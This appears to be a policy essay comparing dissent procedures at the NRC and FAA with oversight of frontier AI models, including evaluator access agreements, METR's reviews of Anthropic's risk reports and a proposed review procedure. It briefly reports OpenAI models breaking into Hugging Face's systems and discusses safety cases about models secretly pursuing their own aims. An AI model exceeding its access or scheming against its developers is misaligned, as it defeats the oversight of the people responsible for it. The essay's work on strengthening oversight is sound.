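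NASA first treated the Starliner flight as less than a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and in 2026 reclassified it as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. The agency's safety advisers had argued that an earlier classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about the crew's return. Starliner won't carry astronauts again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

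### Nuclear inspectors who object

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, has two procedures for dissent. Before a document is final, staff who help write or review it can refuse to endorse it and attach their reasons, which is called non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, anyone on the staff can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion". NRC rules let contractors file one too, whereas the Pentagon's 2011 purchasing rules gave outside specialists no vote.

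A small panel examines the dissenting opinion, and a senior manager decides. The author can suggest a panel member and appeal the decision. Under an older NRC directive, an author who appeals learns the outcome and the reasons, and complex cases need special permission to take more than 120 days. An evaluator who files a minority opinion about a government purchase has no comparable right to an answer.

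Few NRC staff file formal dissents. The NRC (2014) counted 28 dissenting opinions filed since 2004, or two to three a year in an agency of nearly 4,000 people. One dissenter withdrew, and the agency had issued decisions on 24 of the opinions. The count doesn't show how often dissenters prevailed, which would be hard to measure because a manager can reject an inspector's conclusion and still adopt part of the advice.

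Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that its equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected the argument, saying that the plant's earlier earthquake analysis covered the danger, and in 2014 it published both his opinion and its answer. The reactors have run since without such an earthquake, but that is weak evidence against Peck because a dangerous fault can stay quiet for centuries. Because both documents are public, other engineers can check his reasoning and the agency's reply.

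The NRC reported in 2014 that most of its staff would be willing to file a differing professional opinion. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, claims that only 15% would. The NRC's own account presents the same 15% as an encouraging result, so the group probably reversed the figure, which would make 15% the share who would be unwilling.

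The group's other figures are more worrying. In 2015, 13% of NRC staff said they couldn't report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, and the share had risen every year since 2010. In addition, 53% of staff thought their colleagues wouldn't use non-concurrence to raise a safety concern. People may think their colleagues are more timid than they are themselves, but an employee who thinks nobody else objects is less likely to speak up.

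The strongest warning came from inside the agency, in a 100-page study of reprisal that the NRC circulated in January 2018. Renee Pedersen, who wrote it, had managed both dissent programmes for years and was about to retire. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, presents the study as proof that staff are afraid to speak. Utility Dive reports that it included answers from surveys in 2013 and 2016 of employees who had used the procedure for differing professional opinions. Few opinions are filed each year, so the surveys can't have reached many people, and employees who had suffered for objecting may have been more willing to reply, but people who have used the procedure still know best what happens to someone who files.

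Pedersen's study had some effect. In March 2018 the NRC began a project to improve both procedures, which Harrison completed that November with *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018). The agency's later rules for differing professional opinions list Pedersen's study among the reviews they address. But better rules can't guarantee a dissenter a fair next appraisal, because a manager who resents an objection can usually find another reason for a low mark.

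### The vote on the navigation beacons

When satellite navigation fails, pilots fall back on radio beacons on the ground, some of which use a 1950s design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to replace them, but first had to choose a design assurance level, a letter from A to E that determines how rigorously engineers must design and build the equipment. Level A is for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic.

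The Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of that choice on 29 September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *FAA Navigation Aid Safety Rating Overruled, DOT OIG Audit Shows* (2026) describes the sequence. The first safety analyses, finished by August 2022, produced an A. Some programme officials and panel members then objected, and the panel split over whether to count existing safeguards, such as an air traffic controller noticing that a plane is off course. Some members wanted to count a safeguard only if it was always available. A further analysis in May 2023 again produced an A.

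The office that ran the programme reconvened the panel and presented an event tree, a diagram used to estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances of each step leading to it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a beacon gives a false signal on 1 approach in 100,000, that 1 in 50 of those planes has no other guidance in bad weather, and that controllers miss the error 1 time in 20. The estimated chance of disaster is then 1 in 100 million approaches. If the panel leaves out the controllers because they can't always help, the estimate for the same beacon becomes 20 times higher, at 1 in 5 million.

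The real event tree supported a B. Some specialists thought its arithmetic didn't fit the FAA's definition of likelihood. More panel members voted to keep the A than to change it, but the programme office chose B. FAA rules allow this because the officials who sign the document have final authority.

The FAA's safety office signed it too, but attached a written dissent arguing that the programme staff had misapplied industry standards. The office described a plane in bad weather with a faulty beacon, no backup and no help from a controller, and called the outcome catastrophic. An executive in the air traffic service argued that the A rating ignored the growing risk of keeping old equipment in use. This was a serious objection to the dissent, because a stricter rating could make flying less safe in the meantime if it delayed the new beacons for years.

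FAA policy forbids officials from considering budgets in a safety analysis, and the agency never compared the cost of an A rating with that of a B. Some officials told the auditors that colleagues had worried in meetings that an A would cost more, take longer and leave fewer companies able to bid. Bureaucracy Times infers that cost influenced the rating, but the auditors didn't make that finding, and other officials insisted that safety came first.

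Officials approved the B rating in December 2024. The FAA suspended the programme three months later, citing funding and changed priorities, so nobody has built a beacon to either standard under it. The dissent did not change the rating, but it gave the auditors a signed statement of the case against it.

FAA offices also disagreed about whether to adopt interim changes after bird strikes in 2023 sent fumes into two Boeing 737 MAX planes. The inspector general gave that disagreement as one reason for auditing the 737 MAX. The resulting report, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, concluded that the agency had followed its own rules but that the problem needed further assessment.

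If the FAA restarts the beacon programme, its officials will find the safety office's objection attached to the approval. They will then have to decide whether a controller who usually notices an error counts as a safeguard, the question that divided the panel in 2022.

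## Would recorded dissent improve the approval of frontier models?

An objection to a frontier model may describe a version that nobody uses any more, whereas the objection in the FAA's beacon file will still describe the same beacon if the agency reopens the file in five years. Regulators who made some use of written dissent also had months to argue, specialists on staff and accepted ways to measure a fault. Reviewers of AI models have little of this, though they could create some of it.

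### Thirty days and a moving target

Officials get up to 30 days with a model under Executive Order 14409. Reading a dissent takes minutes, but finding something worth writing in one takes much longer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people spent a day a week for three months, about four person-months in all, on one published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Five testers could fit that much work into 30 days only if they did almost nothing else.

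Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would take the stealth of a top human expert and DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked it. The reviewers replied that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

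Outside researchers have had far less time in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three called the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Testers with so little time can often see that something looks wrong but can't prove it, so a useful dissent rule would have to accept "we couldn't check this" as an objection.

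The model also changes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every finding apply to one version, so that evaluators look again after an update. Under DeepMind's model card, by contrast, if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that are missing according to the safety case, because those abilities make a better product. An objection to the test will stay relevant longer than an objection to the model, because testers who gave a model too few tools in March will probably do the same in June.

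### Who can dissent, about what, and to whom?

Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' staff, two groups that often share views about which risks matter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments. However, the companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

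None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased. But a panel of like-minded testers will disagree less often than the facts warrant and, for the reason given in the five-evaluator calculation, its unanimity will be weaker evidence.

Testers don't have settled measures either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's scoring choices. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

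"Severe harm" has no fixed meaning. DeepMind's safety case didn't define it, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold of 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A tester who feared an attack that would kill 80 people would have to object under the bill but not under Barrett and colleagues' definition. Recorded dissent can show the decision-maker that such a disagreement is about a definition and not the test results, though it can't settle the disagreement.

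Secrecy limits who can read an objection. Outside engineers can still check Michael Peck's reasoning about Diablo Canyon, but if the NSA classifies its results, outside experts won't be able to do the same for AI. The only outside readers will be people with security clearances, such as inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees. Trade secrets create a similar problem inside AI companies, where outside evaluators have recently started work.

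### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to get "employee-like access". Six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

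Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Mother Jones thinks the arrangement falls far short of that standard. The comparison is generous, since a bank can't choose its examiner.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

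| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; staff remarks need confirmation before publication |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
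| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models to find faults during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI says in a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for a delay in publication, but it can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

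Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to others.

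The approved list is a serious weakness, because an employee who thinks a safety test was badly designed is the person an assessor needs to meet, and she would first have to identify herself to her employer. Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee told it.

### What METR's disagreements changed

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public under earlier, less generous terms. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws partly on non-public evidence, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and METR tried to indicate where this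 evidence had informed its conclusions. METR (2026) also reviewed two successive versions of a separate report on sabotage and listed the differences between its reviews, which helps readers see which criticisms remained after revision.

The clearest dispute was over a number in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version would have given readers a noticeably calmer impression than the private one.

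METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a personal comment, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying it looked as if the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

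Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They had negotiated the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its own safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

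METR therefore got a faster public answer than most dissenting officials do. But it published its review 113 days after 15 July, too late for a 30-day approval, and there is no public sign that the review delayed a model. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. The update may well have been an improvement, but a company that sets its own threshold can always change it.

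An evaluator's silence is also hard to interpret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another chapter, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers can't know whether the reviewers would have written more boldly if Anthropic couldn't have vetoed the review.

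### Verification bodies and their paymasters

Some lawmakers want evaluators to have legal rights instead of relying on invitations. The FRONTIER Act would give such rights to licensed verification organisations. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California passed a scheme in September 2026 to designate verification organisations, but it doesn't require any company to hire one.

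Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for disputes. The evaluator would write a plan before testing, and an arbitrator would settle arguments over access. If the company disputed a finding, a second panel that took no part in the original evaluation would examine it. The record would show any remaining disagreements. The company and the oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. A classified review could use the same structure.

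The proposal protects the evaluating organisation from the company, but it doesn't give any rights to an outvoted tester inside that organisation. It would need a minority-opinion rule to do that.

The usual objection is that evaluators will be captured by whoever pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators. This would remove the incentive to please a particular client, but it would do less to stop evaluators from becoming too close to the companies they evaluate. Drug companies' fees have paid for FDA reviews since 1992, and the agency still kept in very close contact with Biogen over aducanumab. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that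 evaluate AI, which would probably benefit from such a fund.

### A dissent channel with a brake

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how staff should be able to object if the US government itself built AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). She takes no position on whether the government should build it.

She prefers a channel that has to resolve dissent to one that only reports it to leaders. Her model is the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, which includes a panel and a right of appeal. Contractors could use the channel too, and a dissenter could stay anonymous by sending a representative. But the law may not protect dissenters, because the US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower statutes cover dissent channels.

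Hastings-Woodhouse would also give dissent some force by letting any technical worker who feared an imminent disaster have a training run halted at once. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people within hours, and a board would have the final say. She compares this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull.

Executive Order 14409 gives nobody the power to stop a model's release, so recorded dissent can become a substitute for that power. Officials could collect and answer thoughtful objections to a dangerous model, the company could release it anyway, and the record would make the process look more careful than it was.

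But a brake invites strategic dissent. An official who disliked a company could object to each of its models, and a saboteur could stop a training run by claiming a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of sabotage and suggests that staff might instead only request a pause, which reviewers would have to consider quickly. For model reviews, it would also help to require evidence that a colleague can reproduce and to count each official's objections by company.

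Leaks are a harder problem because a good dissent gathers the most alarming evidence into two pages, which makes it more useful to an attacker or a rival company than the full report. The dissenter could refer to tests by number and leave the methods in a restricted annex.

Blame avoidance could do less visible damage to the record by making testers object too often. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a tester objects to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When she objects, there is a 47% chance that the model is dangerous. Now suppose she worries that investigators will ask why she kept quiet, so she objects to 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. When she objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is now only 15%. She catches more of the dangerous models, but officials have much less reason to act on her warnings.

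### A procedure for an invented review

The invented model described earlier solved 55 of 100 hacking tasks in an ordinary run and 64 after one tester spent three more days on it. The threshold is 60. Five testers could handle the disagreement within the 30 days as follows.

1. On day 1, the NSA Director signs a page that names the exact model version, the threshold, and the tools, hints and hours that testers may use. The threshold can't change during this review.
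2. By day 15, the testers finish their runs and log every attempt.
3. On day 16, before any discussion, each tester writes down a verdict and a forecast. The forecast is the chance that a skilled outside team, using public tools, will get this version past 60 tasks within six months. Four testers write 20% and the fifth writes 80%.
4. On days 17 to 20, they discuss the gap. Two colleagues repeat the nine extra tasks without the fifth tester's hints and solve four, for a total of 59. Everyone then rates the model again.
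5. On day 21, the fifth tester still disagrees. She writes at most two pages with her claim, her evidence, her forecast and the action she wants, which is to treat the model as covered. A colleague from outside the team may present the objection for her.
6. By day 25, the developer replies to the technical points without learning her name. It might show that one of her hints gave away half the solution.
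7. On day 26, a deputy who has seen only the majority's report writes down what he would decide. The Director reads both documents and makes the real decision by day 28, with written reasons if it goes against the fifth tester.
8. On day 30, the NSA publishes one page that gives the number of testers, the split and whether the Director rejected a dissent. The full file goes to the inspector general and the intelligence committees.
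9. When the developer updates the model, testers repeat the nine disputed tasks. If the new version solves more of them, the Director has to look at the dissent again.

With only five testers, the developer or the Director could probably guess who objected, so the representative offers little protection. The procedure would also take testers away from their work for about a week. Congress would have to add a way for dissent to delay approval, for example by letting two dissenting testers out of five trigger a ten-day hold while a second team repeated the disputed work.

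### Measuring whether it helped

After 40 reviews, which would take about a year and a half at one a fortnight, the results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent filed | In 10 of 40 reviews | Almost never, or almost always |
| Dissent answered before release | 9 of 10 | Identical or one-line answers |
| Disagreement dropped | 6 testers who disagreed on day 16 kept their rating but filed nothing | A rising number, which suggests fear |
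| Forecast borne out within six months | Outsiders passed the threshold with 4 of the 10 contested models and 3 of the other 30 | No difference between the groups |
| Director and deputy decided differently | 3 of 10 contested reviews and 1 of the other 30 | No difference between the groups |

The forecasts would show whether dissenters can pick out the models that testers have underrated. In this example they seem able to, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about one time in twenty. Comparing the Director's decisions with the deputy's would test whether reading the dissent changes decisions. Because the two will sometimes differ for other reasons, the deputy should also write a decision in reviews without a dissent.

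Successful dissents could look like mistakes in these figures. If the Director accepts the fifth tester's objection and the developer fixes the model, outsiders won't get the released version past the threshold, and her forecast will seem wrong. The NSA can avoid this by arranging to keep the original version in a secure facility and testing the forecast on that version.
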